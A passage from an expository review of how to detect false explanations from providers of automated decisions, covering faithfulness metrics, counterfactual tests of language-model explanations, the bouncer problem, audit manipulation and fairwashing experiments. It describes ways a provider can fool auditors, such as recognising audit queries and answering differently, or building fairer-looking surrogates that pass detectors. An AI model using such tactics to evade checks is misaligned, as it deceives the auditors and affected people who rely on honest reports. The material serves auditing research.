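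*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019), a review of the field, found that work on surrogates mainly measured fidelity by the difference in predictive performance between surrogate and model. This is a looser test than comparing their decisions, because two models that are each right about 90 percent of applicants can disagree about 20 percent of them if they make their mistakes on different people. Even a surrogate that matches the model's decisions can get the grounds for them wrong, as Rudin argued about COMPAS. This makes it possible to present an unfair model through a surrogate that looks fairer, a practice called fairwashing.

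### When the reference is wrong

Measuring explanation fidelity means treating the trusted method's answer as the truth, but for most models nobody knows the true attribution. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth* starts from this problem, and *XAI-Units* (2025) still describes it as usual. Different methods give different scores for the same decision, and evaluation metrics generally show only how a method performs relative to other methods.

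This matters a lot for a measure meant to catch deception. An honest bank might use another respected method, which gives debts 5 and postcode 0 for the same refusal. Against the reference of debts 3 and postcode 4, the honest bank scores 0.11, lower than the 0.2 scored by the bank that deliberately hid postcode.

The reference method may not depend much on the model. Subhash and colleagues describe a check in which researchers compare the explanations for a trained network with those for a network of the same design whose weights are random. The explanations should differ greatly, but many studies have found methods whose explanations barely change. In a related check, researchers trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it had nothing meaningful to learn. GradCAM's explanations changed as they should, while those from three other gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients,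 remained visually ambiguous. Schneider and colleagues chose GradCAM as their reference partly because it had passed such checks. A method that passes them depends on the model to some degree, but its scores may still be wrong.

### Testing an explanation by removing features

An auditor can avoid the need for a reference explanation by changing the input and watching the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the formulas for two common tests of this kind, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced:

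Sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the cited features)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except the cited features)

Here s is the probability that the model gives to the decision being explained, and x is the full input. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the cited features alone support the decision almost as well as the full input does, while a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the decision's probability falls sharply when those features are removed. To test a list of attribution scores, researchers usually keep or remove the few highest-scoring features, as in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026).

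To apply these tests to an altered decision in the worked example, suppose the bank turns the total t into a probability of approval with the standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The applicant's total of 2 gives her a 0.88 probability of approval and a 0.12 probability of refusal.

| Decision explained | Features cited | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
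| Approval (the model's own) | Income | −0.12 | 0.88 |
| Refusal (altered) | Debts, postcode | −0.88 | 0.12 |

The employee's cover story scores better than the honest explanation on sufficiency, because the model would almost certainly refuse if given only debts and postcode. It scores worse on comprehensiveness, because the model gave a refusal little support to begin with, so removing features can't lower that support much. DeYoung and colleagues intended both tests for the decision the model actually predicted, so applying them to the refusal stretches the definitions. It is also unnecessary, because calculating s(x) for the refusal gives 0.12, which shows that the model did not refuse. Sullivan's elimination test would also reject this cover story, as it did the earlier letter about debts.

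Removing features can also mislead, because an application with no income or postcode may be unlike anything the model saw in training. The model's output may then reflect the strangeness of the input more than the importance of the missing features. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, notes warnings from earlier checks that deletion tests can reward explanations unrelated to the model.

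To measure *infidelity*, which Shanklin and colleagues also describe, the auditor makes many small changes to the input, uses the explanation's scores to predict how much s will change each time, and averages the squared errors. This catches exaggeration without a reference explanation, but like explanation fidelity, it can give tripled and reversed scores the same result. If a model adds up weighted features and the explanation reports those weights, tripling them overstates every change by twice its true size. Reversing them produces errors of the same size in the other direction, and squaring removes the difference. *Faithfulness correlation* avoids this problem by correlating the scores of removed groups of features with the resulting drops in s. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't affect the correlation, while reversing the scores' signs reverses the correlation's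 sign.

### The correlational counterfactual test

Deletion tests don't work on free-text explanations, so researchers can insert a word into the input and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the new explanation should mention the word. Atanasova and colleagues introduced this *counterfactual test* in 2023 and counted how often explanations omitted a word that had changed the decision.

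Siegel and colleagues found two faults in this test. An explanation that repeats the whole input gets a perfect score, because it always mentions the inserted word. The test also ignores the size of the effect. A word that moves the probability of a decision from 49 to 51 percent counts as decisive, while a word that moves it from 1 to 49 percent counts as having no effect.

Their *correlational counterfactual test* measures the effect of each word by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before (P) and after (Q) the insertion:

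Total variation distance = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum is over all possible decisions y. For a choice between two decisions, the distance is 0.02 when the probability of one moves from 49 to 51 percent and 0.48 when it moves from 1 to 49 percent. The final score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that a mention does not indicate whether the word mattered.

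In one example, a language model had to decide whether a text about a carriage pulled by four horses supported or contradicted the statement that the horses were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the text shifted the probabilities by 0.7, and the new explanation was that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. The mention of "joyous" counts in the explanation's favour despite the poor reasoning, because the test only checks whether the word appears.

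The choice of test can change which explanations appear more faithful. When Llama 2 70B answered first and explained afterwards, its explanations left out a decisive word 24.1 percent of the time on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, and 29.3 percent of the time on e-SNLI, which contains the horse example. The ECQA explanations were therefore more faithful by the older test. The correlational test reversed the order, with scores of 0.083 for ECQA and 0.411 for e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned important and unimportant words alike.

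Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, extended the work to 75 models. They also worked out how far a model could game each test, defined as the highest score it could get if its mentions had no statistical connection with what mattered to its decision. That score was a perfect 1 on the older test and 0 on the correlational test. Because the correlational test needs the model's probabilities, which commercial providers do not always reveal, they also tried a simpler version that records only whether the decision changed. It accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the correlational test's results, compared with 9 percent for the older test.

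Correlation also has a weakness, because the score depends on what share of the inserted words change the decision. Suppose explanations mention 80 percent of the words that change the decision and 20 percent of those that don't. By the formula in *Verbosity Tradeoffs*, the simpler version gives 0.60 if half of the inserted words change the decision, but only 0.31 if one in twenty does, even though the explanations are equally good in both cases. The lower share is realistic, since random insertions rarely change a model's decision. The 2025 paper therefore proposes F-AUROC, which uses both brief and thorough explanations from the model and measures how well mentions separate influential words from the rest. This score doesn't depend on how common influential words are, and a value of 0.5 means that the mentions carry no information.

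None of these versions records the direction of a word's influence. A phrase that pushed the model towards approval counts as much as one that pushed it towards refusal. The test could therefore give full credit to a refusal letter that cited the phrase that had led the model to approve the applicant.

### Do the measures agree?

Different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even if every calculation is exact. Suppose a model gives an approval a probability of 0.9 when it has an applicant's payment history, income and debts. With only some of these, the probabilities are:

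| Features available | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| Payment history | 0.6 |
| Income | 0.5 |
| Payment history and debts | 0.6 |
| Income and debts | 0.8 |

If the explanation cites payment history, sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. If it cites income, sufficiency is 0.4 and comprehensiveness is 0.3. Payment history is the better explanation by sufficiency, but income is better by comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity.

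Faithfulness metrics often disagree widely in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular metrics correlated only weakly, and the method that came first on one metric often came last on another. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues used two faithfulness metrics to choose which of a model's free-text explanations to include as examples in its prompts. The metrics disagreed substantially about which explanations were faithful, and the choice of metric affected how much the examples helped.

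Results for chains of thought are similar. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares a new metric with existing ones on a single model and dataset, and reports rank correlations between about 0.10 and 0.30. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three classifiers judged the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning, all from cases where a hint in the prompt had influenced the answer. Overall faithfulness rates differed between classifiers by up to 12.9 percentage points, and rates for one type of hint differed by up to 43.4 points. The ranking of the language models also depended on the classifier. One classifier only checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, which is a weaker requirement than the reasoning depending on it.

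Measures of faithfulness agree more often when they are similar. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.67 between three ways of measuring how much an answer changes after someone interferes with the reasoning. This agreement suggests that the calculations are reliable, but it doesn't test the assumption all three measures share, that a chain of thought is faithful when disrupting it changes the answer.

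Researchers differ over whether low agreement between metrics is a problem. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which studies explanations of a model's uncertainty, treats weakly correlated metrics as complementary because they may capture different aspects of the same property. That could be right, but two useless metrics would also correlate weakly. Telling these possibilities apart requires testing the metrics on explanations whose faithfulness is already known.

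Zaman and Srivastava tested faithfulness metrics by editing a language model into two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both say no, one because the edit made Berlin the capital and the other because it made London the capital. An explanation that mentions Berlin is therefore faithful only to the first version. A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which guessing would do half the time. Across seven metrics, four tasks and two models, no metric consistently beat 50 percent. The most reliable one, which rewords the chain of thought and checks whether the answer stays the same, was significantly better than chance in five of eight tests.

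Some of the worst results are not as bad as they look. Simulatability never scored above 8 percent, but it often gives both explanations the same score, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. On one task, replacing a chain of thought with dots scored 0.8 percent when they recorded only whether the answer changed, but 82.4 percent with the same model when they recorded how far the probabilities moved. The edits were also unreliable on the analogies task, so the explanation labelled faithful may not always have been faithful. Even so, the metrics with graded scores also failed to beat chance on many of the tasks where the edits seemed to work.

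*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a smaller test of the same sort. The researchers first used an outside criterion to predict which of two models would be more faithful. Every metric showed a statistically significant difference between the models, but one ranked them in the wrong order, so significance alone is poor evidence that a metric works.

A model's confidence cannot replace these measures. Brom tested models that choose between listed options and found that the rank correlations between their confidence and the fidelity of their explanations were no stronger than 0.38, positive or negative. Confidence was a much better indicator of whether an answer was right.

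Shanklin and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because people don't specify what an explanation claims. In a refusal letter, "because of your debts" could mean that the refusal depended on the debts, which comprehensiveness tests, or that the debts were enough to justify it, which sufficiency tests. They argue that the explanation's use should determine which claim to test. An applicant deciding whether to pay off her debts needs to know whether the refusal depended on them. Their case study examines such letters, but covers only refusals made by a model and its cut-off, without human intervention. If an employee overruled the model, testing the letter's claim on that model can't show what the refusal depended on.

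## What can be proved about detecting a false report

The applicant has only her own record and the letter, while an auditor may be able to run the bank's model. Several researchers have worked out what someone in her position could prove, even with letters from many other applicants, and most of their conclusions are unfavorable to her.

A loan applicant with a single refusal letter can check whether her debts are as high as the bank claims and whether high debts count against an application, but not whether the debts caused the refusal or whether the model refused her at all.

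### Reversing every decision

Schneider and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that some altered decisions cannot be identified from inputs, decisions and explanations alone. Their example is a provider that always labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats.

Suppose an honest provider's training photos have every cat labeled "dog" and every dog labeled "cat". Given a photo of a cat, its network computes "dog", and the trusted method highlights the whiskers. A deceptive provider trains the same kind of network on correct labels, reverses every answer before reporting it, and highlights the same whiskers as the reason for "dog". Both providers return the same answer and explanation for every photo, so nobody can tell them apart from those alone.

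In symbols, with the two decisions coded as 0 and 1, the deceiver's network computes M∗(X) and the deceiver reports 1 − M∗(X). The honest network, M′, computes M′(X) = 1 − M∗(X), and its owner reports exactly that. (The printed proof has a slip in its last step, which sets a decision equal to its own opposite. The right-hand side should contain M∗.)

The explanations match only if the deceiver explains the reversed system as a whole. In the earlier worked example, income counted towards approval, while debts and postcode counted towards refusal. A bank that had trained on swapped labels would refuse this applicant because of her high income, so a deceiver imitating that bank would have to give the same strange reason. If the deceiver cited debts and postcode instead, anyone who collected enough letters would notice that the bank blamed debts for its refusals but tended to lend to people with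 high debts.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that detecting reversed decisions requires outside knowledge, such as correctly labelled examples, rules from experts or data like the model's training data. In their experiments, they train detectors on labelled examples. But a recipient who knows what a cat looks like can tell only that the answer "dog" is wrong, not whether the provider altered it, because an honest provider whose model was trained on bad data could give the same answer. To prove an alteration, the recipient also needs to know something about the model, for example that it labelled cats correctly when the provider tested it. Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that give auditors access to the model itself.

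The theorem shows only that some alterations can't be detected. It doesn't cover a provider that reverses only some decisions, which may create contradictions that a recipient can find.

### Changing one feature

Theorem 2 describes one such contradiction. Suppose a bank claims that gender plays no part in its decisions, but it approves a man and refuses a woman whose records are otherwise identical. Nothing else in their records could account for the difference, so gender must have influenced at least one of the decisions. More generally, a provider can't hide its use of a feature from someone who finds two inputs that differ only in that feature and receive different decisions.

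This test can be run without knowing who deserves a loan, but it needs two applicants who differ in only one feature. Schneider and colleagues point out that checking every possible input takes too much computing, and that a given set of records may contain no such pair. Collecting more records helps, since 100 records give 4,950 pairs and 1,000 give 499,500, but two real applicants will still rarely have the same income to the dollar.

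It also helps to have both letters. If letters list only the features that favour the decision, a letter might omit gender either because it was irrelevant or because it counted against the decision. Comparing the two letters removes this ambiguity in a model that adds up points and approves any total above zero. If the applicants differ only in gender, it must have contributed more to the approved man's total than to the refused woman's. Either it added points for him, and an honest approval letter would list it, or it took points from her, and an honest refusal letter would list it. If neither letter mentions gender, the bank has hidden its effect from at least one applicant.

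### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, extend this reasoning to any set of hidden features. They compare the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives each a more acceptable reason. The bouncer problem is to work out from a limited number of decisions and explanations whether the decisions depend on something the bouncer won't admit.

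They divide the features into those the provider admits to using and hidden ones it doesn't want to explain. A classifier is *legitimate* if changing the hidden features never changes its decision. They also require each explanation to be true of the person who receives it and to fit the decision. If the provider can still deceive people under these strict rules, it can also do so under looser ones.

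A false report cannot be detected from one decision and one explanation. Whatever the bouncer's real motive, some rule that uses only admitted features would also turn this visitor away. An extreme example is a rule that refuses anyone with exactly this visitor's shoes, clothes and other admitted features, and lets everyone else in. This rule is implausible, but it is enough for the proof, because a single refusal is consistent with both an honest bouncer who follows such a rule and a dishonest one. Le Merrer and Trédan also show that more natural rules are available when the classifier is a decision tree.

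Rules of this kind are very common, because exactly half of all legitimate classifiers fit any single decision. Every legitimate classifier can be paired with its opposite, which reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two refuses this visitor. For example, two permitted yes-or-no features give four kinds of visitor and 16 possible rules, eight of which refuse any given kind.

Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 kinds of visitor and 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. Each decision about a new kind of visitor halves the number of rules that still fit, so 2⁹²⁴ remain after decisions about 100 kinds. Most of them would be absurd as a door policy, so someone who knows which policies are plausible can rule out far more. Because the count weights all rules equally, it isn't the chance of a successful lie.

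### What an incoherent pair proves

An *incoherent pair* is two inputs that agree on every feature the provider admits to using but receive different decisions. In one of Le Merrer and Trédan's examples, two people aged 49 and 62 arrive at a club in disguise, alike in every feature the bouncer admits to using. The bouncer lets the younger one in, saying that the club allows disguises, and turns the older one away, saying that it doesn't. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but the two visitors would find the contradiction if they compared them.

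A legitimate classifier cannot produce an incoherent pair, because it gives the same decision whenever the admitted features are the same. Conversely, if a classifier has no incoherent pairs, its decisions depend only on the admitted features, so it is legitimate. Every classifier that relies on a hidden feature therefore has at least one incoherent pair, and a complete search would find it.

A complete search is rarely possible. Even 24 features with only two values each give more than 16 million possible inputs. Le Merrer and Trédan cite research that found up to 893 features used to place advertisements on Facebook. A search that stops early without finding a pair can't prove that the provider is honest, since one may be among the untried inputs.

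Finding a pair also doesn't show why the decisions differed. Suppose a rejected applicant meets someone with the same payment history, income, debts and length of residence whose loan the bank approved. If decisions are supposed to depend only on those four features, the bank's account of its decisions must be incomplete. But the cause could be an employee's dislike of her, a secret rule or a cheaper model that handled only some of the applications.

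Incoherent pairs also cannot reveal the kind of deception in Theorem 1. If a bank reverses every decision, applicants who would have received the same decision as each other still do, so the reversal neither creates nor removes incoherent pairs. A search for such pairs is therefore a test for hidden grounds, and it catches an altered decision only when the alteration treats similar applicants differently.

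### How many comparisons it takes

To estimate how hard incoherent pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank clients and classifies each as a good or bad credit risk. The networks averaged 77 percent accuracy, compared with the 70 percent that calling every client a good risk would give on the full dataset.

The researchers treated four features as hidden: employment, a combined code for sex and marital status, age, and whether the client was a foreign worker. For each network, they set aside 50 clients and replaced each client's value for a hidden feature with the value from each of the other 49 in turn. This gave 2,450 tests for each feature. They counted an incoherent pair whenever the network's decision changed. They also tested replacing all four features together.

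| Feature replaced | Tests that changed the decision (average) | Standard deviation across networks | Pairs needed, as published | Pairs needed for 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 1.48 | 490 | 246 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 0.51 | 2,555 | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 1.65 | 368 | 327 |
| Foreign worker | 2.27% | 2.17 | 301 | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 3.13 | 160 | 107 |

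The last two columns should agree, because Le Merrer and Trédan say they aimed for 99 percent confidence. If each test has probability p of exposing a pair, then n independent tests all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.01 gives n = ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p). For p = 0.0425, n is just over 106, so 107 tests are needed, but the published number is 160. All five published numbers match the formula if 0.001 replaces 0.01, which corresponds to 99.9 percent confidence. The published counts for employment and age are also swapped, since the feature that changes decisions more often should need fewer tests. Both errors also appear in the version that Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

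The correction reduces the number of tests needed by about a third, but calculating that number still requires knowing p in advance, and someone testing a real bank doesn't know it. If 107 random tests find nothing, she can be 99 percent confident that fewer than 4.25 percent of such tests would expose a pair. That is not the same as being 99 percent confident that the bank hides nothing. The rates also varied a lot between networks. When all four features change, p is 1.12 percent for a network one standard deviation below the average, and she would need 409 tests.

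The formula also assumes that each test starts from a randomly chosen client. An applicant who keeps resubmitting her own file with different ages may never find a pair if her score is far from the cut-off.

A tester who always changed the foreign-worker feature would find pairs in at least 4.4 percent of tests, instead of the experiment's 2.27 percent. The feature has only two values, so when the researchers replaced one client's value with another's, they often put back the same value. Among 50 clients, at most 51 percent of these replacements can change the value. Setting one hidden feature to random values, without regard to what real clients look like, exposed pairs in 8.09 percent of tests, though a provider might notice such artificial profiles. Le Merrer and Trédan accept that more efficient searches may exist.

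The experiment also didn't involve deception. The networks were ordinary classifiers, and the researchers didn't generate explanations, because finding an incoherent pair requires only the decisions and the list of admitted features. The low rates therefore reflect how little these particular networks relied on the four features. A strongly biased model would be easier to expose. Suppose a bank would approve 50 percent of a set of applications if they came from men and 40 percent if the same applications came from women, and every application it would approve for a woman it would also approve for a man. Changing the gender then changes the decision in 10 percent of cases, so 44 random tests would be enough to find at least one changed decision with 99 percent confidence. In this example, women's approval rate is 80 percent of men's, and a US rule of thumb treats any lower ratio as possible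 discrimination.

The version of the dataset that Le Merrer and Trédan used contains "severe errors in the coding information", according to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data. One code covers both single men and women who are not single, so nobody can recover a client's sex from it. The 0.27 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how much sex affected the decisions. The records also date from 1973 to 1975 and oversample bad credits by design, so they are a poor guide to how often a modern bank's customers would find a pair.

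Customers could pool the decisions they receive, as researchers did when they used 43 Uber accounts to study the company's surge pricing. In lending, customers would have to disclose their savings and employment status to strangers. A bank could also limit the number of queries per person, or refuse to publish the full list of features it uses.

### Decisions that vary by chance

These proofs treat a classifier as a function, which always returns the same decision for the same input. A language model that picks its words at random breaks this assumption. If it approves an application in 60 percent of runs, two runs on the same file disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so an incoherent pair from such a model proves nothing about hidden features. A tester would have to submit each version of the file many times and compare approval rates. Distinguishing a 60 percent rate from a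 50 percent rate takes roughly 390 runs of each version, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

A provider may also update its model between two queries. If the bank raised its cut-off on Tuesday, identical applicants on Monday and Wednesday could get different decisions even if the bank reported both truthfully.

### Explanations that don't commit the provider

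Le Merrer and Trédan assume that explanations are logical, meaning that if a reason explains one refusal, the provider refuses everyone to whom it applies. A bouncer who turns someone away for wearing white shoes must then turn away everyone in white shoes. Few real explanations work like this. A bank that says it refused an applicant because of their debts may still lend to someone with the same debts and a higher income, so the second decision doesn't prove that the bank lied about the first.

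If the bank states every feature it uses, an applicant can still look for incoherent pairs by comparing people who match on all of them. She can't work out which features have to match from a letter that names only one or two reasons. Requiring a complete list of features would therefore help detection more than requiring a more detailed reason in each letter.

Even a complete list is not enough when an admitted feature is a proxy for a hidden one. A bank that uses postcode may treat ethnic groups very differently without recording anyone's ethnicity. Changing ethnicity alone would never change a decision, so there would be no incoherent pair. Le Merrer and Trédan leave out such proxies to simplify the argument.

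### Providers that recognise an audit

The assumption most likely to fail is that the provider answers test queries the same way it answers everyone else's. A bank that recognises a test can decide the test case using only the features it admits to using, and the tester will never find a pair. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a case reported by Reuters in 2025, in which regulators in Japan were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. The regulators' searches then made the platform look much better than it would have looked to its users.

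A provider can hide a small bias with very few false answers. Suppose an auditor submits 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and compares the groups' approval rates. Each false answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point. If the gap is one percentage point above the permitted limit, the provider can pass by falsifying two answers.

Auditors can include *canaries*, queries to which they already know the right answer, perhaps because they have asked the same question through the provider's public service. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of catching a manipulation as

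1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

where n is the number of queries, m is the number of changed answers, k is the number of canaries and q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a canary. With two changed answers out of 400 and 20 canaries that the provider can't recognise, the probability is about 10 percent. The formula is an approximation that allows the same query to count twice. An exact count shows that, to be 99 percent sure of catching one of the two changes, the auditor would need to know the right answers to 360 of the 400 queries. At that point there is little reason left to ask the provider. Godinot and colleagues propose a cryptographic way to stop the provider from learning which queries count.

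The auditor's outside knowledge must also stay secret. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) represent that knowledge as a set of plausible models, for example all those that make few enough mistakes on a labelled dataset. The auditor accepts the provider's answers as honest if they could have come from a model in the set, and as fair if they treat the groups equally. A provider that knows the set can pass both tests, whatever its real model does, by answering as a fair model in the set would. The proof requires only that the set contains at least one fair model. If it contained none, the auditor would not need an audit.

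Public benchmarks such as German Credit are therefore poorly suited to catching a dishonest bank. Private data is harder to get in lending than in Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' example, where an auditor of a social media platform collects posts that any fair moderator would have to allow. A lender's records show whether approved applicants repaid, but an applicant the bank refused, like ours, has no outcome to compare with the decision.

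## Experiments on classifiers that make and detect false explanations

Researchers have built deceptive systems to test how convincing false explanations can be and how often detectors catch them. Most of these experiments use ordinary classifiers trained on public data. The best-studied deception falsifies only the explanation, not the decision. For example, a bank might report its model's refusals accurately but publish a surrogate model that makes the original look fairer than it is.

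### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice in *Fairwashing*. They imagine a company whose customers complain of discrimination and demand an explanation. The company could use *model rationalisation*, presenting a surrogate for the whole model that treats groups more equally than the model does. Or it could use *outcome rationalisation*, giving each customer a separate surrogate that reproduces the decision on that person and looks fair among similar people.

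They measured unfairness as the gap between the rates at which two groups receive a given decision. A model that approves 30 percent of men and 17 percent of women has an unfairness of 0.13. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for *rule lists*, which are sequences of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies settles the case. It looks for the lists with the lowest penalty:

Penalty = (1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

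Disagreement is the share of people on whom the list and the model differ. The weight λ keeps the lists short, and β sets how much looking fair matters compared with describing the model accurately. Suppose β is 0.5 and two lists are equally long. The first disagrees with the model on 5 percent of people and has an unfairness of 0.13, for a weighted sum of 0.09. The second disagrees on 9 percent and has an unfairness of 0.06, for a weighted sum of 0.075. The search ranks the second list higher, although it describes the model less accurately. In the experiments, LaundryML produced 50 lists at each setting, and a company could choose among them.

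The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. One used records from the 1994 US census (the Adult Income dataset) to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The other used ProPublica's records of criminal offenders in Florida to predict who would reoffend within two years. Aïvodji and colleagues kept only the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, then chose the one that agreed with the model most often:

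| Dataset | Model's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (by gender) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Florida offenders (by race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

They also ran FairML, an auditing tool that ranks features by influence, on the models and the surrogates. Gender fell from second place in the census model to last in its surrogate, and race fell from fifth to thirteenth. An auditor who saw only the surrogates would have concluded that neither feature mattered much. The Florida surrogate would be risky to publish, though, because it gives the wrong decision for one person in four, and any of those people could discover the error by applying the rules to their own record.

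For outcome rationalisation, the researchers took 2,634 women and 285 Black offenders with unfavourable decisions, and measured unfairness among the people most similar to each. At the highest setting of β, LaundryML found a rule list for every woman that reproduced her decision and had an unfairness of zero. For every offender, it found one that was at most half as unfair as the model. Such lists can be easy to find, because a list that refuses everybody reproduces any refusal and treats all groups the same.

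Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the work on a larger scale, with four datasets, four kinds of model and four definitions of unfairness. The surrogates in their main results are logistic regressions, which add up weighted features. The third column below gives the gap between the groups in the models' own predictions, and the last column gives the agreement that surrogates exceeded while being less than half as unfair as the model:

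| Dataset and prediction | Groups compared | Gap in the models' predictions | Agreement above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income: earning over $50,000 | Women and men | 16–17 points | 92% |
| Marketing: accepting a bank's deposit offer | Ages 30–60 and others | 9–10 points | 96% |
| COMPAS: reoffending in Florida | Black and white | 24–28 points | 81% |
| Default Credit: defaulting on card payments | Women and men | 2–3 points | 90% |

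Of the four results, Adult Income is the best evidence that a simple surrogate can hide a substantial bias and still match the model on more than nine people in ten. Default Credit had hardly any gap to hide. COMPAS had the largest gap and the lowest agreement, so a company that tried to conceal a bias of that size would get about one decision in five wrong. Other researchers have manipulated LIME and SHAP so that they understate how unfair a model is.

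### Why high agreement does not show honesty

A bias can disappear from a surrogate at the cost of surprisingly few wrong decisions. Suppose a bank's model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, and the bank publishes a surrogate that approves 250 of each:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the model | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Approved by the surrogate | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
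| Model's approvals that the surrogate also approves | 250 of 300 (83%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |
| Model's refusals that the surrogate approves | 0 of 200 (0%) | 50 of 300 (17%) |

The surrogate differs from the model on 50 men and 50 women, which removes the gap of 20 percentage points while the two still agree on 90 percent of applicants. Hiding bias against a small group takes even fewer changed decisions. If the disfavoured group made up 100 of the 1,000 applicants and the gap were again 20 points, the surrogate could close it by approving 20 more people from that group, and it would still agree with the model on 98 percent of applicants.

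A real surrogate can't change decisions one by one, because a few simple rules have to produce them all. How much a company can hide therefore depends on the data. In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues estimated this by calculating how unfair the fairest and least fair surrogates were at each level of agreement with the model. For a neural network, the range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS. A wide range shows only that a company could have fairwashed, because an honest company with the same model would have the same range.

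Aïvodji and colleagues tailored surrogates to the people who complained, then tested them on people they had held back. Agreement and unfairness stayed about the same, so an auditor may not be able to expose such a surrogate by testing it on others. Waiting for the company to update its model may not help either. One surrogate for a neural network trained on Adult Income agreed with it 95 percent of the time, and with three other types of model 94, 95 and 93 percent of the time. Some other surrogates did not transfer within the fairness limit, but a drop in agreement is too unreliable to base a detector on.

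### Comparing agreement group by group

The last two rows of the bank's table are a better clue, because they show that the surrogate is harsher than the model towards men and more lenient towards women, as one would expect if somebody had adjusted it to close the gap. Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues used this pattern in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022) to build FRAUD-Detect, which they describe as the first method for detecting fairwashing. An auditor collects the records and decisions of people who complained, runs the surrogate on the same records, and calculates those two rows for each group. The auditor then combines the differences into one number using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the number exceeds a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed. The auditor doesn't need access to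 the company's model but does need to know each person's gender or race.

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that checking whether the surrogate looks fairer than the decisions would also flag honest companies as cheating. Suppose an honest surrogate approves 90 percent of the people the model approves and 10 percent of those it refuses, in both groups. If the bank's model approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the surrogate would approve 58 percent of men and 42 percent of women. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16 without any cheating, because the surrogate makes mistakes.

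On COMPAS, halving the gap shown by one decision-tree surrogate quadrupled the divergence. The researchers also simulated a company that knows about the detector and looks for the fairest surrogate that can pass it. For a model with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 was useless because a surrogate with no gap passed. With a threshold of 0.1, the company's surrogate had to show a gap of at least 0.107.

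Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that their detector is robust, but 0.107 is half the real gap, and the 2021 experiments counted a halved gap as successful fairwashing. A lower threshold would leave less room for fairwashing, but it would also flag more honestly built surrogates, since a simple model can fit one group worse than another by accident.

### Learning to recognise false attributions

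Schneider and colleagues tried to detect false explanations of single decisions, like those in a refusal letter, rather than false surrogates, which cover many people at once. They used film reviews that were either positive or negative, and abstracts of scientific papers from seven fields. Their model was a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words. It classified 87 percent of the reviews and 75 percent of the abstracts correctly. The scores that GradCAM gave each word served as the reference explanations.

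The researchers then created the deceptions. To alter a decision, they reported one that the network hadn't made and attached GradCAM's explanation for the reported decision. To omit grounds, they hid a random set of words that together accounted for k percent of the total score across all the explanations. To add noise, they randomly rescaled the scores as described earlier, with k limiting how far each score could move. For both omission and noise, a larger k means a stronger distortion.

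Their supervised detector is another convolutional network. It receives each text's words, their scores and the reported decision, and it learns from examples labelled as honest or deceptive. When the distortion was slight, accuracy rarely exceeded 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but it rose above 90 percent once the distortion passed a certain strength. For slight noise, the detector did little better than guessing even on its training examples, so it hadn't learned to recognise distorted scores.

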